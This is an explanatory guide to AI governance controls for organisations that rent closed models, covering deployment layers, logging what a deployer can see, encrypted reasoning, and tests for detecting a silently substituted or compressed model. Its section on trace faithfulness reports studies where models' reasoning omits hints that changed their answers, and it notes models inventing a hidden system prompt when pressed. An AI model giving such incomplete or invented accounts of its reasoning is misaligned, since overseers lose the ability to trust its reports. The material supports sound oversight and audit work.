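# Where AI governance controls can sit when someone else owns the model

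## The layers of an AI deployment and who owns them

AI governance controls are measures that keep an AI system within set limits and leave evidence of what it did. For example, a bank might stop its chatbot from giving tax advice, or an AI company might close the account of a customer who writes malware with its model. Many organisations that need such controls own only part of the system. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers called weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model answers well. If the model is closed, the developer keeps the weights to itself and sells access over the internet. Customers then have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs.

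Financial firms mostly build on other companies' models. In the survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of industry respondents used internal workflows built on foundation models (large general-purpose models) from outside suppliers. OpenAI was the most common supplier, used by 76% of industry respondents, and the three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the industry.

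A deployment that uses someone else's model involves up to three parties. The provider trains the model and holds its weights. The host runs the model on its servers for customers, and may be the provider or a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. The deployer uses the model and is responsible for the result. The wrapper is all the software that the deployer, or a vendor it hires, places around the model.

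### One request, there and back

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks an internal assistant to summarise a claim. Before the request reaches the model, the deployer's application adds standing instructions (use plain English, do not estimate a payout) and the documents in the claim file, so the clerk did not write most of the text the model receives.

The application sends this bundle to the gateway, the part of the wrapper through which requests, answers and tool calls must pass. *LLMoxie* (2026), a system for scientific software development, has a common type of gateway. Applications send everything to a single address, and the institution can switch between models on the AWS, Microsoft and Google clouds or on its own computers without rewriting the applications. The gateway in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for running scientific computations, gives every agent one virtual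 model name and chooses the actual model. By default, it sends a scientist's prompt to an open-weight model on a research cloud and uses a commercial provider only as a fallback. An institution can change that policy in one place. A gateway cannot control traffic that bypasses it, as when a clerk pastes the claim into a personal chatbot account, which is outside the wrapper.

The request passes from the gateway to the host, which checks the deployer's credentials and usage limits. Filters usually come next. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud, evaluates prompts and answers for harmful content in real time and filters them using thresholds the customer can configure. A filter can also send a prompt to another model instead of blocking it. In its launch post for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, AWS describes a safeguard that has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer harmful prompts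 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health.

The model then answers, often after generating a longer working text called the reasoning trace. The provider may show, summarise or withhold this trace. The answer passes back through the host's filters, the gateway and the application to the clerk.

Agents complicate this path. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a database or a payment system. The model only produces text, so when it needs a record, it writes a structured request for one. The deployer's application runs the query and sends the result to the model in a new request. One task can take dozens of these round trips, and the deployer can step in at each one. The deployer can't do this with hosted tools, which run on the provider's or host's machines, outside the deployer's gateway. AWS customers can build on Claude through two services.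 On one, Anthropic runs code in its own sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. The other, Amazon Bedrock, lacks hosted code execution and web search in the version covered by Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

### Who owns each step

A deployer that rents a model directly from its provider owns the application and the gateway, and the provider runs everything beyond them. Arrangements vary more when the deployer rents through a cloud, because the company that bills the deployer may or may not host the model.

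AWS offers Claude through two services that differ in who operates them. On Bedrock, AWS operates the servers, and Anthropic states that its own personnel have no access to them. An answer in the thread *Amazon Bedrock* on AWS's customer forum quotes AWS as saying that the model provider delivers the model and AWS copies the software into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls, so the provider cannot reach customers' prompts or the logs. On Claude Platform on AWS, the customer logs in and pays through AWS, but Anthropic operates the service and processes the prompts. This matters to anyone who has to show an auditor's report, because AWS warns that its standard certifications and audit reports do not cover Claude Platform on AWS and that customers must do their own checks.

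Microsoft's model marketplace, Foundry, has the same split inside a single product. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models there and states that customers' prompts are not available to OpenAI. Anthropic operates the service for Claude models, whether they run on Microsoft's machines or its own. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, even when the service runs on Microsoft's machines, Anthropic can review content that its safety systems have flagged, and scores from its classifiers (programs that sort text into harmful and harmless) go to Anthropic's own systems outside Microsoft's cloud. A deployer that wants to keep its prompts from the provider therefore has to ask who operates the service for the model it is renting.

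A model provider can set conditions on a deployment even if it operates no part of it. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some providers require human review of prompts and answers as a condition of AWS offering their models. For Claude Fable 5, one such model, AWS stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days and conducts the review, and Anthropic does not receive the content. If a customer's account is set to zero data retention, meaning AWS does not store prompts and answers after processing them, calls to the model return an error unless the customer has an exemption.

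An organisation that uses the provider's own app owns much less, because the provider runs the application as well as the model. The organisation controls only the settings that the provider offers and its own rules for staff. Claude Enterprise, for example, is a plan for Anthropic's chat product. Companies can buy it through AWS's marketplace, and Anthropic distinguishes it from the services on which customers build their own software.

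An organisation that runs a model from downloaded weights takes over layers that the provider would otherwise control. Some companies, including the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. AWS notes that a standalone copy of DeepSeek's R1 model processes data locally, independently of DeepSeek's data collection systems. Because the copy has no connection to the provider, the provider's filters and account checks no longer apply. Some of the cloud's controls may also not apply. AWS offers ways to restrict access to DeepSeek models across an organisation, but they do not cover models that a customer imports itself or runs directly on rented machines. Whether a bank should want this much ownership depends on what it can do with it, which is discussed in the division of controls at the end.

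| Step | Rented directly | Rented through a cloud that hosts | Provider's own app | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Deployer | Deployer | Provider | Deployer |
| Gateway | Deployer | Deployer | None under the deployer's control | Deployer |
| Servers | Provider | Cloud | Provider | Deployer, on its own or rented machines |
| Filters and account checks | Provider | Cloud, partly on the provider's terms | Provider | Deployer, if it installs any |
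| Weights | Provider | Provider; the cloud runs a copy | Provider | Deployer holds a copy |

Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Foundry belong in the "rented directly" column for most purposes, although a cloud company sends the bill.

### Three places for a control

A model-internal control is a safeguard that is built into the model's weights or relies on reading its internal state while it works. The simplest example is trained refusal. The provider rewards the model during training for declining certain requests, such as helping to forge a payslip, and the model will then usually decline them, whoever hosts it. A deployer with black-box access can test this behaviour from outside but cannot inspect or repair its cause. Anyone who can retrain the model can also undo the refusal training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how to govern models once they are in use, concludes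 that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) removes model-internal safeguards, while controls outside the model can persist.

The provider or the host runs provider-side controls outside the model's weights. Examples include Microsoft's content filter and AWS's power to suspend a customer's access to Bedrock. Some of these controls are meant to protect the safeguards inside the model. For example, when a customer fine-tunes a model on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft tests the result for harmful responses and grades it as deployable or not.

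A wrapper-level control is one that the deployer or its vendor runs. *PegasusAI Studio*, for example, places a simple guard in front of its gateway. The guard scans each prompt for signs of hidden malicious instructions and removes access tokens, which work like passwords, before the prompt reaches any model. It works without the provider's cooperation and in the same way whichever model is behind the gateway.

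Some controls seem to belong to both the customer and the provider. For example, a Microsoft customer sets the threshold for a filter that Microsoft runs. Such a control counts as provider-side because the provider, which runs it, can change it, switch it off or let it fail, and the customer's setting works only as long as the provider honours it.

### Observing, preventing and proving

Where a control sits does not determine whether it observes an event, prevents it, or proves to an outsider what happened. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into nearly the same categories: monitoring, which produces evidence about what a system is doing; enforcement, which intervenes to limit what the system does; and verification, which gives assurance that the evidence is trustworthy.

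Suppliers' invoices might be paid by an agent running in a wrapper that logs each payment after it leaves the account. If the agent pays a forged invoice, the log will contain the amount, time and recipient, but the wrapper will not have prevented the loss. The same wrapper could have prevented it if the deployer had added a rule that holds any transfer to a new recipient until a person approves it. But if a rule blocks payments without recording them, nobody can later find out what the agent tried to do.

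Neither the log nor the rule proves much to an outsider. The company could have edited its own log, so an auditor with reason to doubt the company needs evidence that it could not have altered alone, such as the matching record at the recipient's bank. The equivalent evidence of which model ran would be an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the code and model it is running. Ansari counts the deployer as a possible adversary because it can lie about which model it uses.

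Whether a host's control can prevent harm or only observe it also depends on when the control runs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days for automated offline checks, except traffic from customers with a temporary exemption. By the time a check finds a problem, the customer has already received the answer. AWS may then suspend a customer that breaks its terms or does not respond to its questions, which prevents later requests. Microsoft's filter runs while the service is processing the prompt, so it can stop a harmful answer before it reaches the customer.

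Verification has less technology behind it than enforcement or monitoring. By Ansari's count, a major vendor already has the underlying technology in production for all seven enforcement mechanisms, four of the six monitoring mechanisms and four of the seven verification mechanisms. Those four verification mechanisms are weak forms of proof; one is a provider's own report of how its model scored on a test. A mathematical proof that a stated model produced a stated answer is in a category that Ansari puts roughly five to ten years away. These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. When Ansari tested the mechanisms against different adversaries, their readiness held up only where the deployer cooperates and the user has at most moderate capabilities, but an outside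 auditor cannot assume the deployer will cooperate.

### A bank that rents its model

Consumer lending brings all of these parties into one process. For example, a hypothetical bank receives 20,000 consumer loan applications a month, or about 950 each working day, and uses an agent to prepare them. Real banks have started similar work. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes the first AI agent at TD, a Canadian-American bank. The agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications.

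In the invented bank, an applicant fills in a form and uploads payslips. The bank's software sends these through its gateway to the model, along with the bank's lending rules. The model responds with a request for the applicant's credit report. The software gets the report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of what people have borrowed and repaid, and sends it to the model. The model then drafts a decision to approve the loan, decline it or refer it to a loan officer, and gives reasons. Even the simplest application takes two requests to the model, so the bank sends at least 40,000 requests a month, nearly all containing somebody's personal financial information.

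The bank rents a closed model through a cloud company that hosts it, in an arrangement like Bedrock's. The bank owns the application, the gateway and the account at the credit bureau. The cloud company operates the servers and the filters on them. The model provider owns the weights but has no access to the servers that run the bank's requests. As the deployer, the bank answers to applicants and to its supervisors for every loan it grants or refuses.

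The agent only drafts decisions, but it also queries a credit bureau. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) insist on separating a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action, and the query is an action. It sends an applicant's identity to another company, and in many countries a full credit check leaves a mark on the applicant's file that other lenders can see, whether or not the bank ever uses the draft.

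## Recording what the deployer can and cannot see

If an applicant complains about a refusal, the bank has to explain it from what it recorded at the time. The bank's own systems produced part of that record, and the cloud company supplied other parts, which the bank cannot confirm. Some information an investigator would want never reached the bank. An inventory of visibility sorts the evidence into these three categories before anyone needs it.

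### Making the inventory

A deployer should start the record from one raw request and its raw response, copied at the gateway, because documentation often describes fields that a particular deployment has not switched on. The record should list every field in both, then anything a reviewer might ask about that does not appear there, such as the text of the model's reasoning or the provider's training data.

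The next step is to identify whose software produced each value. The deployer sees an item directly if its own systems created or handled it, as with the text of a prompt. An item is reported if the provider or host sent a value that the deployer cannot fully recompute, and withheld if the deployer receives nothing or cannot read what it receives. For each reported item, the deployer also records what would reveal a wrong value, such as an invoice or its own count.

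Some items need two entries, one for what the deployer can see and one for what it cannot. When a filter cuts off an answer, OpenAI marks the response as incomplete and gives the content filter as the reason, both of which the deployer can see. The classifier's output can stay in the abuse-monitoring logs that OpenAI keeps for itself.

The inventory goes out of date when the model changes. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, when reasoning is switched on, Claude Opus 4.6 returns a summary of its reasoning by default, while Opus 4.7 returns an empty field unless the customer requests the summary. A bank that moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 without requesting summaries would get no error message, and its log would contain no summaries from that day on.

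### One loan application, field by field

Suppose the invented bank's agent drafts a refusal for an applicant who asked for $15,000. The record of the second request, which the bank sends once it has the credit report, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Status | What could expose an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Lending rules, form, payslips, credit report | Seen directly | The bank's source files |
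| Tool call | One credit report, fetched at 10:42 | Seen directly | The credit bureau's bill |
| Answer | Draft refusal with two reasons | Seen directly | The copy in the loan file |
| Model name | Name given in the response | Reported | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| Input tokens | 9,400 | Reported | The bank's own count of the prompt |
| Output tokens | 2,150 | Reported | A count of the visible answer, in part |
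| Reasoning tokens | 1,800 | Reported | Response time, roughly |
| Stop reason | Finished normally | Reported | An answer that breaks off |
| Processing region | Region named in the contract | Reported | The host's audit reports |
| Filter outcome | Not blocked | Reported | Test prompts that the filter should block |
| Filter scores | None | Withheld | |
| Instructions added by the provider | None | Withheld | |
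| Reasoning text | Encrypted block | Withheld | |
| Activations | None | Withheld | |
| Training data | None | Withheld | |

The bank generates the prompt and the tool call record itself, but it can still log them badly. The gateway should store the full prompt after the application has added the lending rules and documents. It should also record each tool call the model generated separately from what the bank's software did, since the software may have refused or altered the call. The bank can record the answer only as it received it, and can't tell whether a filter on the host's side changed it.

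Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. In this record, the visible answer accounts for about 350 of the 2,150 output tokens, which the bank can check by counting. The other 1,800 are reasoning tokens, and the bank has only the provider's count of them. OpenAI reports this count in the usage data of each response, and Google's *Thinking* describes a similar count for its Gemini models. If every application used as many reasoning tokens in its second request, the bank would pay for 36 million a month without being able to check the total.

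The deployer should record whether the region entry refers to storage or processing. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but processes requests within the chosen region in only three of them: the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. If a bank chose Canada, its data would be stored there, but OpenAI might process it and hold it temporarily elsewhere. Either way, the bank sees only the internet address it sent the request to.

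Asking the model is a poor way to find out whether the provider has added instructions to the prompt. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green concludes that neither Claude nor OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a hidden system prompt (standing instructions) when customers reach them through the programming interface. Both would nevertheless answer that they had one, and would produce a made-up but plausible text if he pressed them. Providers may still add other text to the prompt. Anthropic, for example, states that it writes the customer's reasoning settings into it. If the provider reported more input tokens than the bank counted, an unexplained difference would be a sign of added text, although a provider could leave such text out of its count.

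A customer with black-box access receives neither the model's training data nor its activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a request. If the provider publishes a description of the training data, that description counts as reported.

### What the providers return of the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full reasoning trace from customers who build on their models. They offer a summary instead, plus an encrypted block that the customer's software stores and sends back.

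At OpenAI, the customer has to request the summary and, for the latest models, may first have to verify its organisation. The encrypted block appears when OpenAI does not store the response, for instance under zero data retention. The customer returns the block with its next request so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and no setting returns the original reasoning. The "signature" field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. If Anthropic redacts part of the reasoning for safety, that part arrives as a separate block with no readable text. Customers can't reliably get around this by telling the model to write its reasoning into the answer, because several recent Claude models may refuse.

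Google describes its reasoning summaries as abbreviated output. Its page is inconsistent about whether Agent Studio, Google's own testing tool, shows the full thinking process or a summary. Google also sends an encrypted "thought signature". According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models return an error if the customer's software omits a required signature after a tool call. In the interface that Google's *Gemini thinking* covers, every reasoning step has a signature, but its summary may be empty.

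The bank should label any summary in its log as a summary and note which company produced it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* that if a provider generates summaries and answers through separate systems, evidence about the summary does not establish which model wrote the answer.

The loan agent's encrypted reasoning blocks probably include the applicant's income and debts, because the model was reasoning about them, so the bank's log would contain personal data that the bank can't read. A deletion routine that searches for the applicant's name would miss these blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* advises customers who remove personal data from a conversation to also remove every reasoning block that comes after it.

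The provider may also discard a reasoning block that the bank sends back. If the bank switches to a Claude model that can't read the earlier model's blocks, Anthropic drops them without an error, and the new model answers without them. OpenAI drops reasoning when a customer changes model family and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, when the customer edits earlier parts of the conversation. Both companies can list the removals in the response field "input_transformations". The bank should log this field. Otherwise, two applications may look identical in its records even though the model had its earlier reasoning for only one of them.

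### What a signature proves, and to whom

A normal digital signature uses two keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Anyone with the published key, such as an auditor, can confirm without the signer's help that the signer produced a text and that nobody has changed it since.

Green found no signature of this kind in Anthropic's blocks. They appear to be authenticated ciphertext, which is encrypted data that the holder of a secret key can read and check for changes. When a block comes back, Anthropic can confirm that Claude generated it. The bank and its auditor can't confirm anything themselves because they lack the key. Google's version provides weaker evidence, because Google documents a value that developers can insert to skip the check when a tool call did not come from its service. A conversation that Gemini accepts may therefore contain tool calls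 that Gemini never made.

Anthropic's newer models allow an indirect test of the bank's log. Anthropic ties each block to everything before it in the conversation, and can reject the request if any of that has changed. An auditor could ask the bank to resend a stored loan conversation with this check switched on. If Anthropic accepted it, the lending rules and credit report in the log would probably be the ones the model read. The auditor would still be relying on Anthropic, and the test would not cover the draft refusal, which comes after the last block. According to Anthropic, the check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2, but for Claude Opus 5.5 only to those opened on or after August 31, 2026.

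### How often traces reflect what drove the answer

Even a complete and unaltered trace may leave out the real reason for an answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the factors that influenced the model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured faithfulness in 12 open-weight models, whose full traces outsiders can read. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. One kind of hint suggested that the user favoured a particular answer. Hints changed the model's answer 10,276 times, and in each case Young checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

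The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Across all models, the traces acknowledged hints about the user's preferred answer 53.9% of the time.

Young also searched for keywords that showed awareness of the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. A person who read only the answers would have missed most of the influences that the traces disclosed. The bank receives the answer and, at best, a summary of the trace, and Young did not test whether a provider's summary would preserve those disclosures.

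The exact percentages are uncertain, since Young scored the same 10,276 cases using three methods and the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The study included none of the closed models that a bank would rent today, and outsiders can't fully repeat it on models whose raw traces they don't receive. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but both models date from early 2025.

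Tests with planted hints are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that they insert one known cue and look for one expected effect. Its own method, which doesn't need planted cues, also revealed cases where the trace omitted important parts of the decision.

Traces are more useful for some questions than for others. *Would this change your answer?* examines what they omit, but earlier research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. To decide whether an applicant can afford a loan, the model may have to add up several debts and compare them with income, and a trace of that calculation is probably informative. But the applicant's neighbourhood can sway the model without any written steps, so the bank learns little about its influence from a trace that doesn't mention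 it.

The bank does not need a trace to test for such an influence. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) has models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and looks for attributes that affect approvals but never appear in the models' reasoning. The bank could send its own model pairs of applications that differ only in the neighbourhood, count how often the decision changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention the neighbourhood. This would give the bank first-hand evidence on a question for which a summary is weak evidence.

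### Where the log has gaps

The inventory covers only requests that pass through the gateway, and even these may leave an incomplete record.

Hosted tools are one reason the bank can't see everything an agent does, because it sees only what the provider reports about each use. They also offer a way around limits on what an agent may do. With OpenAI's hosted tools, the model can run code in temporary workspaces called containers, and OpenAI deletes a container's files when it expires. If the model uses an outside service through OpenAI's connector, that service keeps the data under its own policy. To check for hosted tools, the bank can search its logged requests for any that enable them. If it permits web search, it can have the model fetch a test page from the bank's own web server, then compare the server's log with what the provider reported. This test works only if the search uses the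 live internet rather than OpenAI's mode that reads stored copies.

A different problem arises when the provider stores the conversation. OpenAI lets a customer continue a conversation by sending a new message and the identifier of the previous response. The model then reads the whole conversation, but the gateway logs only the new message and the identifier. By default, OpenAI stores these responses for at least 30 days, while a complaint about a loan might arrive a year later. To find gaps in its records, the bank can pick 50 logged requests at random each month and try to rebuild from those records everything the model read, except the encrypted reasoning. It can prevent these gaps by switching off storage at OpenAI and sending the full history with each request.

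Fields can also go blank without warning. In the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a responder confirmed that three OpenAI models were returning empty summaries when customers asked for the "concise" kind, though the other kinds still worked. A daily count of empty values in each field would reveal such a fault quickly, if the bank knows how often the field is normally empty.

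Staff may use AI without going through the bank's gateway. A developer might call the model directly with the bank's own credentials, or a loan officer might use a personal chatbot account. The developer's calls appear on the host's bill. If the bill shows 46,000 requests in a month and the gateway logged 40,000, then 6,000 bypassed the gateway. To find personal accounts, the bank can search its network logs for connections to AI services from staff computers, and its expense claims for subscriptions. Neither search will find an employee who photographs a document with a private phone, so the bank also needs to ask staff what they use and give them an approved alternative.

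Purchased software may contain AI features that bypass the bank's gateway. For example, a product that reads payslips might use a language model chosen by its vendor. The prompt the bank logs would then include another model's output, and if that model misread a salary, the lending agent would reason correctly from a wrong figure. The bank can check for this by following one application from the web form to the final decision and listing every product that extracts, summarises or scores any of its contents. It should ask each vendor whether a model does this work, who hosts it, and whether the bank can export its logs. Vendors add such features in updates, so the bank should repeat the check after major releases and require vendors to announce new AI features in advance. It should also keep the original payslip image so that someone can compare it with the figure the agent received.

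## Checking which model answered

The bank's log contains a model name for every loan application, but the company that runs the model supplies that name. If the company served a different model, the bank's pre-launch tests may not apply to the system now drafting its refusals. The bank would also give a wrong answer to a supervisor who asked which model it had used.

### Why the served model can differ from the named one

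A provider can update a model without changing its name. A company that hosts or resells another company's model can also save money by serving a cheaper one in its place. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that advertises Meta's Llama model with 405 billion weights but runs the 70-billion-weight version.

Compression is harder to notice. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and often runs faster, while its answers change only slightly.

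Some differences have innocent causes. A busy host may send requests to a less loaded variant of the model, and serving software can have bugs. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) cite a bug report that the server in LM Studio, a program for running models locally, ignored the requested model name when only one model was running. They also look for hidden instructions and extra fine-tuning, either of which can change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

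A provider may also announce that it sends certain requests to another model. The bank can then tell from the response whether this happened, if it knows which fields to read.

### Declared rerouting: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice.

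At launch, Anthropic reported that fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests may differ. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later update, in August, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives no rate and states only that refusals are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models.

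Customers who build their own software get a refusal by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that they can ask for an automatic fallback on Anthropic's own service, but on Bedrock their software has to resend the request to another model.

| Route | Which model answers a flagged request | How the caller can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps | Opus 4.8 | A notice on screen |
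| Anthropic's programming interface, default settings | None | The stop reason is "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" |
| The same interface with fallback switched on | One that Anthropic recommends, or one from a list of up to three that the customer chose | The model name, a marker where one model hands over to the next, and a record of each attempt |
| Later requests in that conversation, for about an hour | Usually the fallback model, without trying Fable 5 first | The model name and the record of attempts, but no marker |
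| Amazon Bedrock | None, unless the customer's software retries | The stop reason is "refusal", with a category |

A bank should log the model name and the record of attempts for every response. If it counted only the handover markers, it would miss the later requests in a conversation.

AWS gives conflicting accounts of how Bedrock handles harmful prompts. In its launch post, AWS promises to charge only Opus prices when Opus 4.8 answers such a prompt, but its technical page describes a refusal. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, which documents testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute, supports the technical page, because that software ignores the fallback option on Bedrock, so the bank should write its own software to expect refusals. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitor that counts errors will miss it, and an agent that doesn't check the stop reason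 could file an empty draft.

Loan applications rarely concern malware or viruses, but the bank can't assume that its rate is zero. Anthropic warns that the classifiers for two related models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An applicant's uploaded document could therefore trigger one.

Anthropic at first kept one restriction on Fable 5 hidden from users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage about it from the system card, Anthropic's document on the model's tests and safeguards. The restriction limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still responded to these requests and that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that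 rate, a customer sending 40,000 requests a month would have received about 12 weakened answers, and a correct model name would not have revealed the change.

AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised within days. It told Fortune that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that its API would return a reason. Anthropic's documentation now lists frontier model development as a possible refusal category.

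### Fixed test prompts

If nobody has declared a change, the bank has to look for one in the model's answers. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to four open-weight models 500 times each, and the answers contained only the model family and the developer. When asked about size or compression, the models gave the right answer less than 5% of the time.

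A better method is to repeat the same test. The bank could invent 1,100 loan files whose correct outcomes under its lending rules are known. It would send them to the model on the day it approves the model for use and record how many drafts are correct. Each month it would send the same files again, with the same instructions and settings, and compare the new score with the first.

The number of files depends on how small a fall the bank wants to detect. Suppose the model got 80% right at the start and the bank wants to notice a fall to 75%. It accepts a false alarm in 5% of the runs where nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants to catch a real fall 80% of the time (the power). The number of prompts needed on each side is then roughly

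$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.80, $p_2$ is 0.75, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance level and power. The top of the fraction is about 2.72 and the bottom is 0.0025, which gives about 1,100 prompts a side.

If the host sends only one request in ten to the weaker model, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79.5%. The gap is ten times smaller, and because the formula squares the gap, the bank needs about a hundred times as many prompts, or about 100,000 a side. At Fable 5's launch prices, a request as long as the one in the bank's sample log costs about 20 cents. One run would cost around $220 in the first case and $20,000 in the second.

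A monthly test at the 5% level will also produce false alarms. Even if the model never changes, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46%, so the bank should repeat a failed test before it complains. It can use fewer prompts by comparing the two runs file by file. If most files that the model got right in the first run are still right in the second, most of the information is in the few that changed.

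Accuracy is a poor way to tell whether a model has been compressed, however many questions the tester can ask. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Cai and colleagues measured 78.17% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 and 77.84% for its compressed 8-bit version. By the formula above, detecting that difference would take about 250,000 questions per model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the compressed version scored higher, at 33.21% against 29.55%.

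### Comparing whole answers

Two models can be equally accurate and still phrase their answers differently. A two-sample test uses this. It compares two collections of answers to the same prompts and estimates whether they differ by more than chance would explain. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

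Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers drawn at random from the first collection, $y$ and $y'$ are drawn at random from the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The function $k$ measures how similar two answers are. Cai and colleagues used the number of positions at which both have the same token. If both collections come from the same model, answers are as similar across the collections as within them, so the result is close to zero.

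Suppose the bank asks for a one-word decision on a borderline loan, and $k$ is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. At launch the model answered "approve" 80% of the time and "refer" 20%. Today the split is 60% and 40%. Two launch answers match with probability 0.68, two of today's answers match with probability 0.52, and a launch answer matches one of today's with probability 0.56. The squared MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

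To find out whether 0.08 is large, the bank pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of at least 0.08, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced this kind of test for language model services in 2024 and used it on services that offered Llama models. Cai and colleagues then tried using it to detect compressed models, with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. For the smaller models, it detected the switch to an 8-bit version less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from that version. It did better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, it detected the switch about 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate of a test at the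 5% level.

Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell original models from compressed ones by their text, but the classifiers were correct only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier research they cite, the same method was about 98% accurate at distinguishing models from different families and around 80% accurate at distinguishing larger and smaller models in one series. A bank that has only the text to examine has a reasonable chance of noticing that a different model has replaced its own, but a poor chance of noticing 8-bit compression.

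Some services also return log probabilities, which record how likely the model considered each token. These are more sensitive than text to a change in the weights. However, the provider has to supply them, and the tester needs its own copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Bedrock supplied log probabilities.

### The rank-based test

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that works on ordinary user prompts and needs only one answer per prompt from the service. It also needs a local copy of the named model. In their experiments, it worked as follows:

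1. Send 100 prompts to the service, once each.
2. Run the local copy 100 times on each of the same prompts.
3. Score every answer. At each position, the local copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains, so predictable answers score low.
4. For each prompt, find the fraction of the local answers that scored lower than the service's answer, and break ties at random.
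5. Check whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the named model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. About ten of the fractions should fall between 0 and 0.1, another ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the fractions depart from an even spread:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

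Here $u_i$ is the $i$-th smallest fraction and $n$ is the number of prompts. With only two prompts, fractions of 0.25 and 0.75 would give the lowest possible value, about 0.04, while 0.90 and 0.95 would give about 0.50. The tester rejects the claim that the models are the same if a value at least as high as the observed one would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers from a compressed model between none and all, and averaged the detection rate over that range:

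| Compressed model | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

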